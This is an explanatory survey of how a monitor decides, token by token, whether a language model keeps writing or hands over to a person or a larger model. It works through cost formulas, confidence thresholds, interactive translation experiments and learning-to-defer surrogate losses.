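# Handing text generation to a person token by token: how the choice is made and what it costs

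## How text is written token by token, and what a handover costs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. If the model's vocabulary contains "low" and "er" but not "lower", it writes "lower" as two tokens. Before each token, a monitor, which may be a simple rule or another model, decides whether the language model continues or hands over to a person. In a handover, the person may write one token, a longer stretch of text or everything that remains.

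The monitor's problem is mainly one of cost, because people are slow and expensive, and mistakes that nobody catches are expensive too. Much of the recent research is about a version of the problem without people, in which a small, cheap model writes most of a text and a large, expensive one supplies the difficult tokens. The same reasoning applies when the helper is a person, but the costs may well differ.

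### Writing without a monitor

A language model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The model first scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

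A separate rule then picks a word using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, here "all". Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time. The program appends the chosen word to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a set length. This is autoregressive generation, in which each output becomes part of the next input.

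The basic loop has no step for going back, so a poor choice stays in the text and the model conditions every later token on it. Sampling is very likely to produce some poor choices because the improbable words in the tail of the distribution, though individually rare, together make up a sizeable share of it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that with a 3 percent chance of an implausible word at each step, the chance of at least one in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.97^500, which is practically 1. Greedy decoding avoids the tail but produces generic and often repetitive text.

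Designers therefore tend to choose something in between, often by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, although the model and the prefix are the same. The probability depends partly on a setting, which matters if it is used as a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the token is to be right.

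### The loop with a monitor in it

Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, add a monitor, which they call a rejector, to this loop. At each step the rejector takes the original input and the prefix and returns a number. If the number is below zero, the model writes the next token; otherwise an expert does. Either way, the new token joins the end of the prefix, and the rejector runs again for the next one. The prefix may soon contain tokens from both the model and the expert, and the model continues from the expert's tokens just as it would from its own. Rayan and Tewari see this as an advantage because one early correction can keep the model on course and reduce later calls to the expert.

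Rayan and Tewari allow the expert to be a human or a large model, but no people took part in their experiments. In one experiment, a larger summarising model helped a smaller one write news summaries of at most 20 tokens. In the other, the optimisation program Gurobi completed delivery-style routes that a neural network had begun. Gurobi cannot usefully supply one stop at a time, because producing a single stop takes about as much work as finishing the route. For experts of this kind, Rayan and Tewari instead have the monitor pick one point in the sequence, and the expert produces everything after it.

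A human writer fits neither description well. People can supply a single word, but they don't think in tokens like "er", and someone who has read half a paragraph to fix one word may well prefer to finish the sentence. A single-token handover to a person is best understood as a simplification that makes the arithmetic easier.

Systems that switch between two models run essentially the same loop, but they differ in when the monitor acts and when control returns. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such systems and tests it on five methods, all of which switch only between models. In R-Stitch, one of the five, the monitor acts after the small model has produced its token. It measures how widely the small model's probabilities are spread, and if the spread is too wide, the program discards the token and the large model writes that position again. The large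 model keeps control until its own probabilities are concentrated enough. Three of the other methods (CITER, R2R and Co-LLM) return control after a single token.

### Adding up the cost of a text

Suppose that all the costs involved can be expressed in one unit, such as minutes of work or money. The cost of a whole text is then the sum of four parts:

total cost = (per-token human cost × tokens the person writes) + (takeover cost × number of handovers) + (loss from wrong tokens left standing) + (cost of running the monitor)

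The per-token human cost applies to each token the person writes. The takeover cost is a fixed charge for each handover, however short, and covers noticing the request, reading the prefix and deciding what to write.

The closest published parallel comes from driving. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) defines the cost of a simulated journey as the sum, over time steps, of the cost of the action taken, the cost of having a given driver in control and the cost of any switch between drivers. The paper includes the switching term because two patterns of control can give the human the same share of the driving and produce equally good results, but one may involve many more switches, each of which adds to the human's mental load. It assigns no cost to the monitor itself. The switching term can also assign a cost to giving control back to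 the machine, which the formula above does not.

Work on text has mostly left out the takeover cost. Rayan and Tewari count the model's loss when the model writes and the expert's cost when the expert writes, then average the result over the length of the text. If the expert's cost is constant, ten tokens written in one sitting cost the same as ten written on separate occasions. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume an idealised setting in which switching between models costs nothing. They also look for the best expected result within a fixed computing budget instead of assigning a cost to errors.

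For two models this omission is a reasonable but inexact approximation. Fu and colleagues point out that a request often has to wait because the second model is still busy with other work. Their software reduces the rest of the overhead by keeping the first model's working state in memory while the second model writes, so that taking the text back involves little more than appending the new tokens. A person has no equivalent shortcut and must read all the tokens added since they last looked, and how long that takes has to be measured.

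*SynAct* (2026), which concerns programs that learn tasks from expert feedback, reports the expert's tokens and turns separately, and its results suggest how much these two human costs can differ. In a single round of learning, its method uses 15 to 20 times fewer expert tokens than two rival methods. The gap in turns is wider, at one call compared with 50 to 100. The paper reports both units on the grounds that turns are the scarcer resource with a human expert. This is plausible, though the paper's figures do not test it, and a formula with only a per-token price would leave out the number of turns.

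### A reply of 200 tokens

An example with invented penalties illustrates the trade-off. A model writes a reply of 200 tokens, 8 of which are wrong. Each wrong token left in the reply adds 10 to the total penalty, each token the person writes adds 1, and each handover to the person adds 4. The monitor adds nothing. The person is always right, and errors are independent of one another. Each handover lasts for one token, unless the person writes the whole reply.

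| Policy | Human tokens | Handovers | Errors left | Total cost | Total if takeovers were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| Person writes everything | 200 | 1 | 0 | 204 | 200 |
| Perfect monitor | 8 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| 6 errors caught, 2 false alarms | 8 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 28 |
| 6 errors caught, 10 false alarms | 16 | 16 | 2 | 100 | 36 |

A false alarm is a handover at a point where the model's own token would have been acceptable. The last two monitors catch the same six errors and differ only in their false alarms, but one lowers the total cost by 20 compared with leaving the model alone, while the other raises it by 20. Even the perfect monitor only halves the cost, because each of its eight corrections still takes 5 units of the person's effort.

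The break-even point follows from comparing the two options at a single token. If the model's next token has probability p of being wrong, letting the model continue has an expected cost of 10p. A handover always costs 1 + 4 = 5 and removes any error. It is therefore better only if 10p is greater than 5, that is, if p exceeds 5/10. In general, the threshold for p is the per-token human cost plus the takeover cost, divided by the loss from a wrong token.

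This threshold is demanding because only 4 percent of the tokens in the reply are wrong, so the monitor has to find places where the chance of error is more than twelve times the average. The monitor with 10 false alarms is worse than no monitor, even though it catches three quarters of the errors and wrongly flags about 5 percent of the good tokens, which would be respectable for many classifiers. Good tokens outnumber bad ones by 24 to 1, so even that low rate produces more false alarms than caught errors. Each error caught saves 5 and each false alarm wastes 5, so a monitor that catches six errors is worth having only if it raises at most five false alarms.

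In the final column of the table, where takeovers are free, the threshold falls from 5/10 to 1/10, and the monitor with 10 false alarms goes from a waste to a clear improvement, at 36 against 80. Results from pairs of models may therefore not apply to people, since the same monitor, making the same mistakes, could look good in an experiment with two models and do harm in an office. With a takeover cost of 9, the threshold would be 10/10, and no single-token handover could save anything.

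Du and colleagues offer a rough check on whether an error rate of 4 percent is realistic. They tested a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on answers that a model 144 times its size had written to mathematics and programming problems. At each position, they gave the small model the correct preceding text, and its top choice for the next token matched the answer 92 to 95 percent of the time. The other 5 to 8 percent are not all necessarily errors, since a different token may be just as good, but the result supports the idea that errors are confined to a small minority of positions.

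### What the example takes for granted

The calculation depends most on the assumption that errors are independent, which allows the costs to be added up token by token. Du and colleagues identify a case where this sum is exact. If every model eligible to write a position would write the same token, the text that follows is the same whichever model writes it, so the lowest-cost choice at each position gives the lowest total cost. In ordinary generation, a wrong token changes the prefix, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* claims that a single implausible token derails everything after it. If that is even partly right, a loss of 10 is too low for an early error, and the threshold for intervening early should be lower.

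The example assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the person were wrong one time in ten at the point of handover, the expected saving would shrink to 10(p − 0.1), and the threshold would rise from 5/10 to 6/10. The example also counts nothing for running the monitor. Counting even 0.1 per token would add 20 over the whole reply and cancel the entire saving from the better of the two imperfect monitors.

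A takeover costs 4 whether the person has 10 tokens to read or 190, which can hardly be true of real readers. The 4 is also added for every correction, which makes sense only if the errors are scattered. If all eight errors came in a row, a single handover could correct them at a total cost of 12 instead of 40. Once the person has taken over, each further token costs 1 instead of 5, so the right decision depends on who wrote the last token as well as on the chance of error in the next.

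Finally, the example assumes that each token is clearly right or wrong. Experimenters have to use a cruder test. In their summarising task, Rayan and Tewari count a token as wrong if it appears nowhere in the reference summary.

Even if all of this held, the threshold of 5/10 would be useless without an estimate to compare with it. There are three main views of what the monitor should estimate. The first is that it should hand over when the model is unsure, which in practice means when a confidence score falls below a set level. The second is that it should learn its rule from the errors and costs of both parties, so that it hands over when the person is likely to do enough better to justify the expense. The third, which *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defends with other programs in the person's place, is that it should judge each handover by its intervention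 value, which is how much better the finished result is likely to be if control passes now than if the model continues.

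## The first view: hand over when the model is unsure

The simplest monitor compares a number the language model has already produced with a fixed threshold. The model produces this number at every step, so the monitor can act anywhere in the text. It needs neither a second model nor a record of people's past corrections to learn from. It can also work with some models that run on a company's servers. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek as companies whose interfaces return token probabilities with the text. These interfaces return only some of the probabilities, so any entropy calculated from them is likely to be slightly too low.

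Some evidence also supports using these numbers. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared ten signals from inside translation models, none of which needs training on marked errors. The signals from the output probabilities were the best at locating mistakes, ahead of those from the models' attention patterns or intermediate layers.

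### Probability and entropy

One common confidence score is the probability of the token the model chose. If the model writes "all" after "So long and thanks for", as in the earlier example, the score is 0.44.

The other is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the candidates, where p is each candidate's probability. The four candidates in the example, at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, give 1.75 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four candidates. A model that put all its probability on one word would have an entropy of 0.

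Entropy and the chosen token's probability can disagree. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.8 bits, although the top token's probability is the same. Entropy can also be computed before the model picks a token, while the other score can only be computed afterwards. If sampling happens to pick "that" in the example, the chosen token's probability drops to 0.08, which shows that the draw was unlucky, while the entropy stays at 1.75 bits.

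### Setting the threshold from the costs

The classic rule for setting the threshold comes from pattern recognition, where a system may decline to classify a doubtful item. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for declining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out the usual modern version, in which the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount c for declining. If the most probable answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when p is above 1 − c and decline otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers only if p is above 0.8, so it makes the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

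This is equivalent to the break-even calculation for the reply of 200 tokens. With the values used there, c is 5/10, so the model should continue only when its token has more than a 0.5 chance of being right. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, which is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is at least c. That version also covers errors that differ in seriousness, such as a wrong dose and a clumsy adjective.

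Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the monitor hands over to the person. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives "all" a probability of 0.59, and the monitor doesn't hand over. At most one of these probabilities can be the true chance that "all" is right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of item. A text monitor could perhaps use one threshold for names and numbers and another for words like "the".

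Another difficulty is that entropy is not a probability of error, so Chow's formula cannot convert a cost into a threshold in bits. Designers have to find the threshold by trial, using texts in which people have already marked the mistakes. The method still needs some data from people, though less than a trained monitor does.

### Confidence in interactive translation

Machine translation researchers were working on this kind of monitor long before large language models. In interactive translation, which began with the TransType project in the 1990s, the system proposes a translation, and a translator reads it from left to right and corrects the first error. The system keeps everything up to and including the correction and proposes a new ending. This loop is close to the one described earlier, except that the translator normally checks every word. Researchers used confidence scores to reduce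 that checking.

Ueffing and Ney (2005), in *Application of Word-Level Confidence Measures in Interactive Statistical Machine Translation*, used word-level confidence measures to decide when the system should stop proposing words. They scored each proposed word by the highest probability that any word of the source sentence would translate into it, taken from a statistical dictionary rather than from the translation system's own output probabilities. If every possible next word scored below the threshold, the system stopped and waited for the user to type another character.

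They tested this on technical manuals with a simulated user, a program that accepted whatever part of a proposal matched the reference translation. For French into English, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of proposed characters that were correct from 64 to 78 percent, while the share of keystrokes saved fell only from 65 to 61 percent. When the method also took account of the text already accepted, a measure that balances these two quantities improved over the original system by 5.6 points for French into English and 13.4 points for English into German. However, the average proposal shrank from 15 characters to 6, and the number of proposals per sentence rose from 15.4 to 17.8. Ueffing and Ney note that the user has to read each proposal and decide whether to accept it, so the proposals were better but the user had more of them to judge.

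González-Rubio, Ortiz-Martínez and Casacuberta (2010), in *Balancing User Effort and Translation Error in Interactive Machine Translation*, applied the threshold to whole sentences. The system translated each sentence automatically and combined the dictionary scores of its words into a sentence score. If the score was above the threshold, the system accepted the translation unchecked. Otherwise, the translator worked through the sentence interactively until it was right. At a threshold of 0 the system is fully automatic, and at 1 the translator checks everything. Thresholds in between give up some translation quality to reduce the translator's work.

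They measured the work by the word stroke ratio, the number of words the user has to type divided by the number of words in the sentence. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short word sequences the output shares with a reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. On 800 Spanish sentences from the Bulletin of the European Union, one setting reduced the word stroke ratio by 20 percent relative to full checking, with a BLEU score of 87.

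The user was again a simulation that always typed the reference translation, so every sentence it handled matched the reference perfectly, and the score of 87 fell short of 100 only because of the sentences that nobody checked. Some of that shortfall came from harmless differences in wording. For example, one unchecked sentence said "e-commerce" where the reference had "electronic commerce", which lowered the BLEU score.

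The same three researchers moved the decision down to single words in *On the Use of Confidence Measures within an Interactive-predictive Machine Translation System* (2010). The simulated user checked only the words the system flagged and accepted the rest. At the best threshold, the user typed 30 percent of the words, 40 percent fewer than in ordinary interactive translation, and the final text was only about 4 edits per 100 words from the reference. This is surprisingly good given how poor the flags were. They were wrong for 37 percent of the words, while the better of two trivial policies, flagging everything or flagging nothing, was wrong for 41 percent.

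The way the experiment counted effort is probably part of the explanation. The word stroke ratio counts typing a word but not looking at a flagged word and leaving it alone, so false alarms add nothing to it. In the 200-token reply, whether a monitor was worth having depended on the effort spent on false alarms.

### Learned word scores

Navarro and Casacuberta (2022), in *Neural Models for Measuring Confidence on Interactive Machine Translation Systems*, replaced the dictionary with neural networks trained to predict how much each word adds to the quality of a translation. The obstacle was that measures such as BLEU score a whole sentence, while a word-level monitor needs a score for each word. They solved this with reward shaping, a technique for dividing one final reward among the steps that led to it. A word's score is the quality of the translation up to and including that word, minus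 its quality up to the word before:

score of word t = R(first t words) − R(first t − 1 words)

If the first four words of a translation score 0.30 and the fifth brings the total to 0.38, the fifth word receives 0.08. The word scores add up to the score of the full sentence. For BLEU, Navarro and Casacuberta put a blank token in place of each missing word, because otherwise the penalty for short output would have changed at every step.

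They trained four such networks, one each for BLEU, METEOR, chrF and TER, all of which compare a translation with a reference. In use, each network predicts the score of each word from the source and the translation so far, without a reference. The monitor flags every word below the threshold. The user approves or corrects the first flagged word. After a correction, the system retranslates the rest of the sentence and flags words in the new text. All this has to happen within about 100 milliseconds, or the user notices the delay.

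The test used the same Spanish–English material as the 2010 experiments, again with a simulated user. When the user checked everything, the word stroke ratio was 0.35. With the network trained on BLEU, it fell to 0.18 at a final quality of 70 BLEU, a reduction of 48 percent. The other three networks reached the same quality with ratios between 0.27 and 0.29, a reduction of about 20 percent. This roughly matched the best of the statistical scores the same authors had tried a year earlier.

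The 48 percent cannot be compared directly with the 20 percent that González-Rubio and colleagues obtained with sentences, because it comes with a much larger loss of quality (70 BLEU instead of 87). Navarro and Casacuberta consider their figures pessimistic, since the simulated user was given only one reference translation to work towards, when another might have taken less work. But the simulated user could also correct any word without understanding its context, by copying the word in the same position in the reference, and its reading time was not counted. It is hard to say which bias is larger without testing real translators, which the paper leaves to future work.

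The threshold was also awkward to set. A sentence's score is at most 1 and is divided among its words, so most word scores were tiny. Nearly all the change in behaviour happened between thresholds of 0.04 and 0.1, so a small adjustment could move many words from approved to flagged.

The method still used a confidence threshold, but it had lost some of its original appeal because it now required training additional networks to do the scoring. Each had the same architecture and size as the translation model and learned from reference translations of about 214,000 sentences.

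### Why long outputs look doubtful

A monitor that decides whether to hand over a sentence or a whole answer has to combine many token scores into one. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studies how to do this when a small model answers first and a larger one takes over the doubtful cases. The larger model takes the place of the person and rewrites the entire output.

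The obvious way to extend Chow's rule is to use the probability of the whole output, but this makes the model more likely to hand over long outputs. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities (or, in logarithms, their sum), so every token with a probability below 1 lowers it. If a model gives every token 0.95, an output of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.60 and one of 40 tokens has 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would keep the shorter output and hand over the longer one, even though every token in both has the same probability.

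Averaging the logarithms removes this effect but creates others. Gupta and colleagues found that later tokens tend to have higher probabilities than early ones, so short outputs, which consist mostly of early tokens, have low averages. Their monitor therefore handed over too many short outputs. An average can also hide a single bad token. An output with 39 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.05 has an average equivalent to 0.92 per token. That is better than an output with all 40 tokens at 0.90, although a person would probably much prefer to check the output with the bad token.

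Length is somewhat relevant to the decision to hand over, but summing the scores exaggerates its effect. In French-to-English translation, the small model's longest outputs were often bad because it had begun to repeat itself, and a monitor with perfect knowledge of both models' quality would also have handed over long outputs more often than short ones.

Gupta and colleagues measured each rule by the area under its deferral curve, which plots output quality against the share of outputs handed over, and compared it with handing over at random. On a set of trivia questions, the sum did 13 percent worse than random and the average did 4 percent better. On French-to-English translation, the sum did 3 percent better than random and the average did 1 percent worse. They also tried quantiles, which use the one token score at a fixed rank in the output. The lowest score was good at finding repetitions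 and unknown symbols, while a score near the top of the ranking identified short, doubtful outputs. No single quantile was best on every task, so they trained a rule that combines several.

Designers still use the simple summaries. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a paper on errors in generated program code, includes both the length-adjusted probability and the lowest token probability among its confidence scores. The problem affects monitors that hand over longer stretches of text, but not those that act on one token at a time. For example, the sentence monitor of González-Rubio and colleagues used an average of this kind as one of its two scores.

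### Tests against errors that people marked

Recent tests in translation give fairly discouraging results on whether token confidence finds real mistakes. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) used translations from English into five languages by two open models, Llama3-70B and Aya23, in which human annotators had marked the errors. They chose a threshold on 100 sentences per language and tested it on another 534. Sarti and colleagues covered 12 translation directions and three models, and counted as errors either the words annotators had marked or those editors had changed.

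Both report F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found and runs from 0 to 1.

| Test | Baseline | Token probability | Entropy | Best trained detector | Agreement among editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marashian and colleagues, Llama3-70B | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Marashian and colleagues, Aya23 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Sarti and colleagues, Aya23 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.24 | – |
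| Sarti and colleagues, mBART-50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | – |
| Sarti and colleagues, NLLB | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

In each row, token confidence does better than the baseline, usually by a modest amount, and worse than a detector trained on human judgements. The baseline is roughly what a monitor would score by flagging every word. Scores cannot be compared across rows, because the share of wrong words differs and Sarti and colleagues chose each threshold with hindsight.

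An F1 of 0.13 is too low for the 200-token reply, where at least half the flags had to be right to break even. A monitor with that score and half its flags right would find only about 7 or 8 percent of the errors. With the same score, a monitor that found a third of the errors would have about eleven false alarms in every twelve flags.

The last column of the table makes the results look less bad. When six professional editors worked on the same translations, one editor's changes predicted the others' with an average F1 of only 0.41, so part of what looks like failure by the monitor is disagreement about what counts as an error. Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, tried to limit this disagreement by counting only single-word errors that clearly changed the meaning, but the scores were no better. Methods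 that traced low token probabilities back to the source words scored 0.10 and 0.12. Their own method, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each source word, scored 0.19. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged what was an error, rather than a person.

Marashian and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely the confidence scores match the actual share of correct tokens, and here entropy did well. After rescaling, it was off by only 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 10 to 15 for probability. A well-calibrated score can still have a poor F1. If 95 percent of tokens are right, giving every token a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the 5 percent that are wrong.

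The two models in Marashian and colleagues' test date from 2024, and newer ones might behave differently. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that, in models that reason at length before answering, token-probability patterns track both the correctness of the answer and the confidence the model states in words. But those patterns cover a complete line of reasoning, and a monitor for single tokens needs a much finer signal.

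### Several good wordings

The main objection to this approach is that a model may be unsure which word to use without being at any risk of error. "So long and thanks for" can continue sensibly with "all", "the" or "your", so "all" is almost certainly fine. But because its probability is only 0.44, Chow's rule would have a person look at it, at a penalty of 5. The rule was designed for problems with one right answer, where probability given to one candidate is evidence against the others, but in text the candidates may be synonyms.

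Marashian and colleagues make this objection about translation, where almost every sentence has several good versions. Their calibration results fit the objection, since where the scores were inaccurate, they understated how often the tokens were right. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, give an example from programming. A model naming a new variable has many names to choose from, so the one it picks will have a low probability, which a programmer may mistake for a sign of a bug.

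One reply is that a choice between acceptable wordings can still matter to the person. Sarti and colleagues found that uncertainty scores correlated better with the number of editors who changed a word than with a single editor's changes. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be places where another editor would have changed the word. Handing over at these places helps if the person cares about style, but hardly helps if they are only there to prevent mistakes.

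Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is in a word, since the confidence it states need not fall just because the word has synonyms. Marashian and colleagues tried five ways of doing this. Llama3-70B did best when asked to rate each word on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which gave an F1 of 0.17 instead of 0.13. With Aya23, the same method gave 0.10, worse than entropy. The method also needs a separate request for every word.

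The most direct reply is to measure uncertainty about meaning. Semantic entropy does this by drawing several answers from the model, grouping those that mean the same and calculating the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about a date ten times. Six answers mean 4 November, in various wordings, and four mean 14 November. The groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If all ten answers meant 4 November, the entropy would be 0, however they were worded. *The First Token Knows* (2026) describes a similar score, the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the model's standard answer. A second model judges agreement by checking which answers imply each other. In this example, the score would be 0.6 if the standard answer was 4 November.

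This deals with the objection but takes more computation. As *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, semantic entropy always requires several sampled answers. A monitor that drew ten continuations before every token of a 200-token reply would need 2,000 continuations. Each would have to run at least to the end of a phrase, because a token such as "er" has no meaning to compare. The method is practical for a whole answer, or perhaps at the start of each sentence, but using it at every token loses the advantage that made confidence attractive, which is that it takes little computation. *The First Token Knows* proposes measuring entropy at the first meaningful token of the answer, which takes only one run. That may be enough for a date or a name, but in a longer text the word that matters can come much later.

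Grouping by meaning also doesn't catch mistakes the model makes confidently. If all ten samples give the same wrong date, they agree perfectly and the monitor lets the date through.

Two experiments with people suggest that these weaknesses matter in practice, although both highlighted doubtful words in a finished text rather than handing over control during writing. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 24 professional translators correct machine translations. One group saw highlights where the model was uncertain, another saw highlights from a trained detector, a third saw highlights based on earlier editors' corrections, and a fourth saw none. No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster, not even those based on human corrections, so inaccurate scores cannot be the only problem.

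Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers correct code from OpenAI's Codex model. Highlighting the tokens with the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to change made the participants faster and their edits better targeted. This was an easy test for the second method, because the earlier programmers had worked on the same three pieces of code.

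## The second view: learn the rule from the errors and costs of both parties

A confidence score doesn't account for how likely the person is to be wrong. Suppose a model is writing a letter to a customer, and its next token has a 0.6 chance of being wrong in two places. One is the name of the customer's street, which the person can look up in a file. The other is the year an old contract ended, which nobody wrote down, so the person would have to guess and would be wrong just as often. A monitor with a confidence threshold treats the two places identically. Handing over the street name removes a likely error, but handing over the year only replaces the model's guess with an equally unreliable one that takes more of the person's time.

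Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning meant to tell such cases apart. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it in 2018. Rayan and Tewari credit them, along with Cortes and colleagues (2016), with showing the limits of confidence thresholds and arguing that the monitor should itself be a trained model. The monitor is trained on data about both the person's and the model's performance, so it can learn that the person is reliable on street names but no better than the model on lost dates. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced a training method for classification that leads to the best rule if there is enough data.

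### The loss for each token

In the original setting, the model makes one prediction about one item, such as a diagnosis from a scan. If the monitor keeps the prediction, the system incurs the loss from any error the model makes. If the monitor hands the item to the expert, the system incurs the expert's cost, which can be a fee, the expert's own errors or both. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues describe this cost as money for a human expert and as computing for a larger model.

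Designers can train the monitor together with the model or afterwards, with the model fixed. Training them together lets the model concentrate on items the expert handles badly. Training the monitor afterwards is more practical with a large language model because it avoids retraining the model. Rayan and Tewari take this second approach.

If the item is a text, the original setting allows only one decision for the entire output. The expert then has to redo all of it, at a cost that grows with its length, even if only a few tokens are wrong. Rayan and Tewari's answer is to apply the same loss at every position:

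loss at token j = l_j if the model writes it, or c_j if the expert writes it

loss of the text = (loss at token 1 + loss at token 2 + … + loss at token L) / L

L is the number of tokens, l_j is the loss from using the model's token, and c_j is the cost of asking the expert for that token. In text, l_j is usually 1 for a wrong token and 0 for a right one. In a series of numbers, it could be the squared error. The cost c_j can be a fixed fee or the expert's own loss. It can also vary with the input and the prefix, so whether the same expert is a good choice can change from token to token.

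The best rule follows from comparing the two options. The monitor has to act before anyone knows the right token, so it can only use expected values. For a given input and prefix, letting the model continue has an expected loss of E[l_j], and asking the expert has an expected cost of E[c_j]. The monitor should take whichever is smaller:

hand over if E[l_j] > E[c_j]

The loss for the text is an average, so minimizing every term also minimizes the average, provided the prefixes stay the same.

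Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert costs the same amount c everywhere and a wrong token counts as 1. E[l_j] is then the chance that the model's token is wrong, and the monitor should hand over to the expert when that chance exceeds c. A threshold on an accurate confidence score is therefore the best rule when the expert's quality and cost are the same at every position. The two views differ only to the extent that the expert's quality or cost varies.

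In the 200-token reply, a handover was worthwhile if the model's chance of error, p, was above 0.5, or above 0.6 if the person was wrong one time in ten. In general, if the person is wrong with probability q, the threshold is 0.5 + q. For the street name, q is close to 0 and p is 0.6, so the monitor should hand over. For the contract year, q is 0.6, so the threshold is 1.1, which p can never reach.

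### How the monitor learns the rule

The monitor gives each position a score r, and it hands over when r is zero or more. Training normally adjusts such a score in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss above gives no direction to follow. Moving r from −2 to −1 changes nothing, because the model still writes the token, and at zero the loss suddenly jumps. Rayan and Tewari therefore train the monitor on a smooth substitute, called a convex surrogate loss:

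surrogate loss at token j = l_j × φ(r) + c_j × φ(−r)

One possible φ is the logistic function, φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is large when z is far below zero and near zero when z is far above it. The model writes the token when r is low, which makes φ(r) large, so the first term penalises keeping a bad token. The second term penalises asking an expensive or unreliable expert. "Convex" means that the loss is bowl-shaped as r varies, so there is no local minimum above the lowest point where training could stop.

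The effect is easiest to see when each party's token is either right or wrong and there is no fee. If the model is wrong and the expert is right, only the first term counts, and training raises r. If the model is right and the expert is wrong, training lowers r. If both are right, the position has no effect on the monitor. If both are wrong, the two terms have equal weight and push r in opposite directions, so r moves towards zero.

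Over many similar positions, the logistic version of the surrogate is lowest at r = ln(E[l_j] / E[c_j]). If the model is wrong 60 percent of the time at such positions and the expert 30 percent, the best score is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is above zero, so the monitor hands over to the expert. With the percentages swapped, the best score is about −0.69, and the model continues. In both cases the sign of r agrees with the ideal rule.

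Rayan and Tewari's consistency theorem establishes this in general. Training that minimizes the average surrogate loss also minimizes the average original loss. The theorem holds for the logistic function, the squared function (1 − z)² and any other φ that gets the sign right in ordinary two-way classification. It assumes that the language model stays fixed and that the monitor can take any mathematical form.

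Real monitors have limited flexibility and limited training data, so Rayan and Tewari also bound how much worse a trained monitor can be than the best one of the same form. The first part of the bound grows with the monitor's flexibility, measured by how well monitors of that form could fit pure noise. The second part shrinks as the number of training texts, n, grows. With losses and costs of at most 1 and 95 percent confidence, the second part is 2 × √(2 ln 40 / n), which is about 0.17 for 1,000 texts and 0.05 for 10,000. A possible gap of 0.17 is large when a wrong token counts as 1. Bounds of this type are usually pessimistic, but this one guarantees little to someone with only a few hundred texts annotated by a person.

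The theorem also requires the expert's cost to stay above some positive minimum. Rayan and Tewari's summarising experiment does not meet this condition, because the cost is 0 whenever the expert's token appears in the reference summary. This is probably harmless, since the proof uses the minimum only to keep E[l_j] + E[c_j] away from zero. Adding a tiny cost to each request would satisfy the condition.

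A more serious limitation is that the proof compares monitors on the same prefixes. In use, monitors that make different decisions soon produce different prefixes, because each handover can change the text that follows. The theorem guarantees the best decision for the next token at a given prefix, but not the best finished text.

### Handing over the rest of the text once

Rayan and Tewari's second monitor, for experts like Gurobi, chooses the position j from which the expert finishes the text. The loss is the error in what the model wrote before j plus the cost of having the expert finish from there. The expert writes the whole text if j = 1, and the model does if j = L + 1.

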